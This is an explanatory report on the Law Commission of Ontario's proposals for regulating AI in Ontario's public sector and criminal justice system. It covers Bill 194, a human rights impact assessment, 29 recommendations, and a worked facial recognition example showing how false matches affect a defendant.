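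The LCO's central argument was that regulation and individual legal challenges depend on each other, because rules achieve little if people cannot contest particular decisions, and individual lawsuits cannot repair a whole system. It cited three systems that had searched government data for irregularities in people's benefits: Robodebt in Australia, MiDAS in Michigan and SyRI in the Netherlands. All three caused great harm, and the governments reformed or cancelled them after legal challenges.

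The LCO recommended that Ontario put the framework into legislation, extend it to municipalities, agencies, courts and tribunals, and hold off on high-risk AI until the framework was in place. It also recommended a separate framework for criminal justice and a provincial version of the federal directive, and repeated its 2021 proposals for registries, impact assessments, audits and independent oversight.

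The LCO also recommended that Ontario not use its Crown Liability and Proceedings Act, 2019 to block negligence claims over government AI systems. The Act had widened the government's immunity from lawsuits to cover how it carries out policy as well as the policy itself, as Legal IT Insider's *Law Commission of Ontario AI report demands government accountability* explains. The LCO warned that a person suing over a "black box" system, one whose workings nobody outside can inspect, might face an impossible burden of proof. But it thought the existing rules of evidence and civil procedure were probably adequate for the time being, and asked only that someone monitor them.

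In 2022, the LCO declined to recommend a separate "right to contest AI" because too many legal and technical questions were unresolved and it considered regulation, human rights and administrative law more urgent. Those priorities were defensible, but the decision left people relying on ordinary appeals and lawsuits. The LCO itself expected that in many AI cases only the best-resourced litigants would be able to pursue them.

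### Bill 194 and EDSTA

Ontario introduced Bill 194, the Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, in May 2024. Its part on AI had three sections and was about a page and a half long. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Submission To Government of Ontario Bill 194 Consultations* (2024) made 11 recommendations that June and criticized the bill for leaving most of the important decisions to regulations. Cabinet can make and change regulations without a vote in the legislature, so the public might have little chance to debate them.

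In November the LCO sent a legislative committee a second submission with the same title and the wording of specific amendments. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Submission To Government of Ontario Bill 194 Consultations* (2024) names Thomas and Lindsay as the project leads. The main differences between the bill and the LCO's proposals were these:

| Issue | Bill 194 as drafted | What the LCO proposed |
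|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Use AI responsibly while protecting privacy | Add human rights and procedural fairness |
| Bodies covered | Those that regulations name, in circumstances that regulations set | All public sector entities, expressly including police, courts and tribunals |
| Public information | No AI registry | A registry entry before a system goes into use, and notice to anyone it helps make a decision about |
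| Impact assessment | None required | A provincial assessment of privacy, human rights and procedural fairness |
| Oversight | No independent AI regulator | An AI Commissioner appointed by the legislature, and a public review within two years |

The LCO's biggest concern was which public bodies the bill covered. On its reading, the bill's definition of a public sector entity left out police services, courts and tribunals, so they could adopt facial recognition or automated risk scores without meeting the new requirements. The LCO considered these the riskiest uses of AI in the public sector.

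The proposed notice to individuals would also have told them of "their right to contest" the AI system's use. This went further than the LCO's 2022 position, but none of the LCO's proposed amendments would have created such a right.

The Ontario Bar Association was more relaxed about the bill. Its *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (2024) commended the government for acting and called the adoption of AI "inevitable", the word Thomas had rejected for criminal justice tools in 2020. The association expected many of the details to appear in the regulations and looked forward to commenting on them then. One practical argument for this approach is that regulations are easier to update as the technology changes. The LCO worried that nothing in the bill guaranteed regulations on human rights, registries or police use.

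The AI provisions became law later in 2024 as part of the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act (EDSTA). Thomas and Fritsch (2025), in *Introduction and Summary*, quote the Act's definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That definition is broad enough to include a machine-learning bail tool, but under the bill's wording, the AI duties applied to a public body only once a regulation had named it and set the circumstances in which they applied. The Act's practical reach in 2026 therefore depends heavily on regulations, an arrangement the LCO had opposed.

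In April 2025, Thomas and Fritsch still saw "wide and consequential gaps" in the law on AI in criminal justice. By then Ontario had a Responsible Use of AI Directive. This was some progress for the LCO, which had asked for a provincial directive in 2022, though it had wanted the directive to supplement detailed legislation, not replace it.

### The human rights assessment

The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) could produce its own AI assessment without waiting for legislation. In December 2021, it announced a joint project with the Ontario Human Rights Commission and the Canadian Human Rights Commission, and in 2022 it called for a "made-in-Ontario" human rights assessment for AI. In November 2024, the LCO and the Ontario commission released the Human Rights AI Impact Assessment, the first AI impact assessment based on Canadian human rights law. This step-by-step guide helps public and private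 organisations assess their own systems and build human rights protections into the design.

Thomas had said in the 2021 interview with Canadian Lawyer that a government's AI impact assessment should disclose what a system is for, how it might affect human rights, what data it uses, what remedies people have and how the government will evaluate it. For the invented bail tool, the assessment would disclose that the tool learned from arrests. When considering human rights, the organisation should then ask whether police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct. If it cannot find out, it has good reason not to use the tool for bail, however accurate the scores look.

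The joint assessment is voluntary, and an organisation that completes it can still go ahead with a flawed system. Bill 194 as drafted did not require a human rights assessment. The LCO's proposed amendments would have required public bodies to publish their assessments on the registry and reduce the risks they found, with measures such as independent audits and bias correction for riskier systems.

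Human rights law still applies to an organisation that ignores the assessment. The Law Commission of Ontario noted in 2022 that the province's Human Rights Tribunal can order an organisation to correct a systemic problem as well as compensate an individual. But someone first has to discover the discrimination and bring a case. In the bail example, they would again need to know how many offences the police had missed.

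## AI in policing and criminal courts, 2025 to 2026

In 2022 the LCO recommended a separate framework for AI in criminal justice. Its AI in Criminal Justice project worked out what that framework should contain, publishing its first papers in April 2025 and its final report in October 2026.

### How the LCO built the project

The project opened with five papers. Thomas and Ryan Fritsch edited the series and co-wrote the introductory paper. Fritsch, who led the project, also wrote the second paper, the Law Commission of Ontario's *Law Enforcement Use of AI* (2025). Outside authors wrote the other three. Armando D'Andrea of LAO covered bail and sentencing with Gideon Christian, the Calgary law professor who had co-written the critical commentary on the LCO's 2020 paper. Paula Thompson of the Ministry of the Attorney General and the defence lawyer Eric Neubauer wrote about trials and appeals.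 Brenda McPhail of the Information and Privacy Commissioner's office, Marcus Pratt of LAO and Jagtaran Singh of the Ontario Human Rights Commission wrote about oversight.

Four of these nine authors, including Thomas and Fritsch, worked or had worked at LAO, and none worked for a police service. Police contributed mainly through the advisory committee, which included the Toronto police's chief information security officer and officials from the courts, the prosecution service and the Solicitor General's ministry. Two members from the Canadian Civil Liberties Association joined the committee later.

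The papers asked questions and made no recommendations. The LCO then took written submissions until July 2025 and held two roundtables, one in Vancouver in June on police facial recognition and one in Toronto in August on AI evidence. In all, it heard from more than 1,400 people, according to the Canadian Bar Association's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (CBA National Magazine, 2026). Fritsch said in Law360 Canada's *Law Commission of Ontario seeking answers on use of AI* that he hoped to send the government final recommendations by late 2025 or early 2026. The LCO published them in *AI in Criminal Justice* on 22 October 2026.

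Thomas and Fritsch wrote the executive summary of that final report. *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice* (So, 2026) credits them with writing the report itself. It is unclear how they divided the drafting.

### What police and courts already use

*AI & Policing*, an academic survey, reports that Canadian police services use or are exploring facial recognition, predictive policing, licence plate readers, gunshot detection, social media monitoring and AI-drafted police reports. RCMP investigators use AI to investigate complex financial crimes and to pick out real victims among thousands of images of child sexual abuse. Crown prosecutors may use approved prompts in Microsoft Copilot to draft legal memos, and courts have used AI to help with research, transcripts and judgment writing.

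CBA National Magazine reports that the United States has about 140,000 automated plate readers and that police in England and Wales scanned more than 4.6 million faces with live facial recognition in 2024. Drawing on other countries' experience, the project treated AI risk scores for bail and sentencing as a problem that Canadian courts should prepare for. The exact extent of Canadian use is unknown. In *AI Evidence in Criminal Justice*, his report on the Toronto roundtable, Fritsch (2025) notes that almost no one tracks how much AI is used in Canadian criminal proceedings.

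The LCO took seriously AI's potential to make investigations cheaper, help find missing people and speed up the handling of complaints against police. Thomas and Fritsch also thought many AI tools might partly address long-standing concerns about racialised criminal justice. The American bail tools had disappointed on this point, so this benefit needs more proof than the others.

They grouped the risks under seven headings: bias, surveillance, secrecy, "black box" systems, unreliable data, weak oversight and poor access to justice. Several of these can occur together even when nobody intends to mislead a court. In a 2024 murder trial in Washington State, the judge excluded an "AI enhanced" video after finding that the software had added detail that was not in the original. Participants in Toronto worried about a less visible form of this problem, in which doctors and social workers use AI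 to write or summarise reports that a criminal court then accepts as the expert's own work.

The project's central finding was that no Canadian government had enacted laws or regulations specifically on the use of AI by police or criminal courts. The University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas Canada* likewise found no express statutory rules on AI in criminal proceedings. The Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the Criminal Code and privacy law still apply, and courts have already used privacy law to judge whether facial recognition was lawful. EDSTA, Ontario's 2024 law on public sector AI, does not provide such rules. The province had still not made any regulations under its AI provisions, according to Mondaq's *AI Governance Reimagined*, an article on principles that two Ontario watchdogs issued in January 2026.

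Older rules can also fit AI badly. The federal and Ontario evidence statutes make it fairly easy to admit electronic records. That makes sense for a bank statement, because a computer that is working properly will usually record a payment correctly. But a facial recognition system can work as designed and still identify the wrong person.

### The 29 recommendations

In Canada, Parliament makes the criminal law, including its rules of procedure and evidence. The provinces run most policing, the courts' administration and legal aid. The LCO therefore addressed most of its recommendations to Ontario:

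| Recommendations | What would change | Who would act | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | One "responsible AI" framework would guide police, prosecutors, courts, defence lawyers and legal aid | Ontario government | Provincial |
| 4–9 | A statute would set minimum requirements for AI in criminal justice | Ontario legislature, by amending EDSTA or passing a companion law | Provincial |
| 10–15 | AI systems would fall into risk categories, with safeguards to match | Ontario government | Provincial |
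| 16–20 | Ontario would gain a public AI registry, standard risk assessments, purchasing rules and a dedicated supervisory body | Ontario government, with existing police oversight bodies filling in at first | Provincial |
| 21–24 | Courts would have specific rules for evidence that AI creates or enhances | A joint federal-provincial committee, then the lawmakers and rules committees responsible | Shared |
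| 25–29 | Defence lawyers and justice institutions would get more money, training and expertise | Ministry of the Attorney General and LAO | Provincial |

The framework would require public disclosure of AI use, an impact assessment designed for criminal justice, and ongoing audits. It would also guarantee judicial independence, since a government could influence judges' decisions, even unintentionally, by choosing the software they rely on.

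The LCO wanted the statute's preamble to set out a precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious harm is a reason to hold back. A preamble guides how courts read a law but usually creates no duties, so the principle would have little force unless later sections put it into practice. One such section would require police to report their AI use to two existing bodies, the Inspector General of Policing and the Law Enforcement Complaints Agency, which would publish a report every year.

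Risk categories have the most effect when one of them is a ban. In its 2025 submission to the federal government, *National Sprint on Canada’s National AI Strategy*, the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) asked for explicit criteria to separate authorised, high-risk and prohibited systems. If Ontario used the same categories, it would have to decide whether police and courts should use a tool at all, a question that Silver and Christian thought the LCO had dealt with too quickly in 2020.

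The purchasing rules would cover "digital sovereignty", broadly meaning Canadian control over data and systems that foreign companies supply. Prosecutors' use of Copilot, an American product, is an obvious case for the rules to address.

The main limit on the provincial recommendations is that Ontario cannot regulate how the RCMP, a federal force, operates. The same submission asked Ottawa to commit to addressing AI in criminal justice, including the systems that law enforcement uses. Even if Ontario adopted every provincial recommendation, a person investigated by the RCMP might have less protection than one investigated by Toronto police.

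The final group of recommendations is closest to Thomas's earlier career. LAO would set up an AI Centre of Excellence to train defence lawyers, set standards of competence, research AI cases and support test cases. The LCO also asked the Attorney General's ministry to pay for more legal aid in cases with AI evidence. This part of the package is probably the easiest to enact, since it needs no new statute, and also the easiest to reverse, as the 2019 cut to LAO's budget showed.

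### A facial recognition match, step by step

A hypothetical case shows how the proposals would help a defendant. A camera films a shop robbery, and police compare a still from the video with 500,000 photographs in their database. The software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons, so the search will produce about five false matches. Police will have those names, plus the robber's if he is in the database and the software finds him.

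An officer puts the face that looks closest in a photo line-up, the shopkeeper chooses it, and police arrest the man in the photograph. The software selected that face because it resembled the robber's, so an honest witness could easily make the same mistake, even though the shopkeeper's choice seems to confirm the match independently.

The defendant's first difficulty is finding out about the facial recognition search, because the police file may emphasise the shopkeeper's identification. Some of what the public knows about police use of the technology comes from freedom of information disputes. Canadian Lawyer's *AI on trial* describes a series of appeals to Ontario's privacy commissioner over facial recognition, including one about the Peel police's use of Clearview AI. With a public registry, the defendant's lawyer could check whether the police service had such a system and would know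 to ask about it. The registry would list systems, but probably not individual searches.

A compulsory impact assessment would help before police used the software on anyone. It should record the error rate, the size of the database and whether the software makes more mistakes with some racial groups. It might also prompt the police service to treat a match as only a lead. Whether such an assessment exists today depends on local police policies. The defendant's lawyer could use its figures at a hearing, although the assessment itself would not give the defendant one.

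The Crown must already disclose relevant material to the defence, but Fritsch reports from the Toronto roundtable that existing principles may be too vague for AI, where "disclosure" could mean source code, training data, performance tests, developers' notes or different versions of the same program. This defendant's lawyer mostly needs simpler information: the other candidates on the list, their scores and the error rate. If rules made these standard disclosure, the defence would not have to argue for each one.

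A bail hearing comes soon after an arrest, moves quickly and has a lower standard for evidence, so a weak match could help keep the man in jail long before a trial judge examined it. Participants in Toronto wanted courts to deal with AI evidence early in a case for reasons like this.

At trial, the accused can already argue that the search violated the Charter, ask the judge to exclude the match as unreliable, and cross-examine the shopkeeper. But it is unsettled whether AI output counts as novel science, expert evidence or something else, so the Crown's burden is unclear. The LCO's joint committee would recommend basic safeguards. The obvious model is the set of civil rules that a subcommittee of Ontario's Civil Rules Committee proposed in July 2025. Under those rules, a party relying on AI evidence would have to identify the software and its training data and show that the results were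 valid and reliable. If the other side alleged that the evidence was fabricated, the court would exclude it unless the party relying on it proved that its probative value exceeded its prejudicial effect.

The roundtable participants thought these rules would set an important precedent for criminal cases. The LCO fully supported them in its *Consultation on proposals for Rules of Civil Procedure relating to evidence* (2025). Wilbur reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026) that the committee had draft rules by November 2026 and expected to release the text that month.

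In Law Times' *Toronto lawyers' org questions need for proposed Ontario civil rules changes*, the Toronto Lawyers Association pointed out that people doctored photographs long before AI, and that the law already requires parties to show that such evidence is authentic. This is a reasonable objection to special rules for deepfakes. It does not help much with the robbery case, where the video and photograph are genuine, the software did produce the match, and the dispute is over how much the match proves.

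New evidence rules also might not apply to this case, because the Crown could rely only on the shopkeeper's testimony and never offer the match in evidence. The LCO's recommendation covers AI evidence in investigations as well as in court, so the rules could still apply if the committee writes them that broadly. The committee would also have to decide whether to hold both sides to the same standard. Participants in Toronto discussed a different standard for the defence, which usually has less money. A strict rule for everyone could stop a poor defendant from using software to clarify a video that clears him.

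Money affects every earlier step. The defendant may need an expert to explain why a false match rate of one in 100,000 comparisons can still give police mostly wrong names. LAO's proposed centre could do that research once and share it with lawyers in other cases involving the same software, or support a test case. Disclosure would probably still help this defendant most, because his lawyer cannot use an expert, an assessment or an evidence rule to challenge an undisclosed search.

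### Provincial law or local policy

Ontario has no provincial framework for police AI, so local police boards set the rules, according to Global News' *London police latest Ontario force to introduce artificial intelligence framework*. Toronto's board has a policy that sorts AI technologies by risk, much as the LCO now wants the province to do. London's policy, which draws on those of Toronto, York and Peel, requires "meaningful human oversight" and an annual report to the board on compliance and risk, though parts of that report may be too sensitive to publish.

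There is a good case for local control. The boards have acted while the province has not, and Thomas and Fritsch credited some police services with taking important steps. Local bodies can also reject a technology. CBA National Magazine reports that in 2026 more than 50 American cities cancelled their licences with Flock Safety, a company that sells plate readers. The cities did not have to wait for a national law, and a permissive one might have made it harder for them to refuse.

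However, a person's protection then depends on which police service makes the arrest. A board's policy also cannot bind prosecutors on what to disclose or judges on what to admit, which is where the robbery defendant most needed help. If courts are left to fill the gaps, Fritsch's roundtable report notes, litigation lags years behind technology, produces narrow precedents and favours the Crown, which has more resources than most defendants. Participants suggested that legislation and certification could help assess AI tools faster, so courts might not have to test the same software from scratch in each case.

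Britain has longer experience of letting local police forces choose their own AI tools. Marion Oswald, a law professor at Northumbria University who studies AI in criminal justice, told CBA National Magazine that Canada should avoid this model and create a central legal framework. For *The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement*, Lawal, Kotsoglou, Oswald and colleagues interviewed police, prosecutors, barristers and technology staff in England and Wales and examined the gap between how designers meant the tools to work and how people experienced them. In *New standards body needed to stop ‘AI wild west’ in policing*, the British law reform charity JUSTICE similarly calls for an independent body to set standards for police AI in statutory codes.

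The LCO asked for a provincial baseline, which would leave boards free to set stricter rules or refuse a technology. That division seems right, because the argument for central law is strongest on disclosure, evidence and minimum testing, and weaker on whether a particular city should buy licence plate readers.

### Early reactions

Fritsch has been the report's main public voice. He told the bar association's magazine that self-governance models exist but "we need more comprehensive, coherent policies". He also discussed the recommendations on a legal education podcast, Law Syrup's *AI in Criminal Justice (with Ryan Fritsch)* (2026). Law360 Canada's *Ontario urged to regulate AI use in criminal justice sector* led with the LCO's warning that inaction would expose people to more police surveillance and privacy violations.

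By early December 2026, no public response from the Ontario government, police services or defence lawyers' organisations had been found. The Law Commission of Ontario says its consultations found "broad consensus" on the need for clear legal standards, meaningful oversight and safeguards. Agreement on these general aims is weak evidence of support for the specific recommendations, because a police service could want clear standards and still oppose a precautionary principle, a public registry or a new supervisory body.
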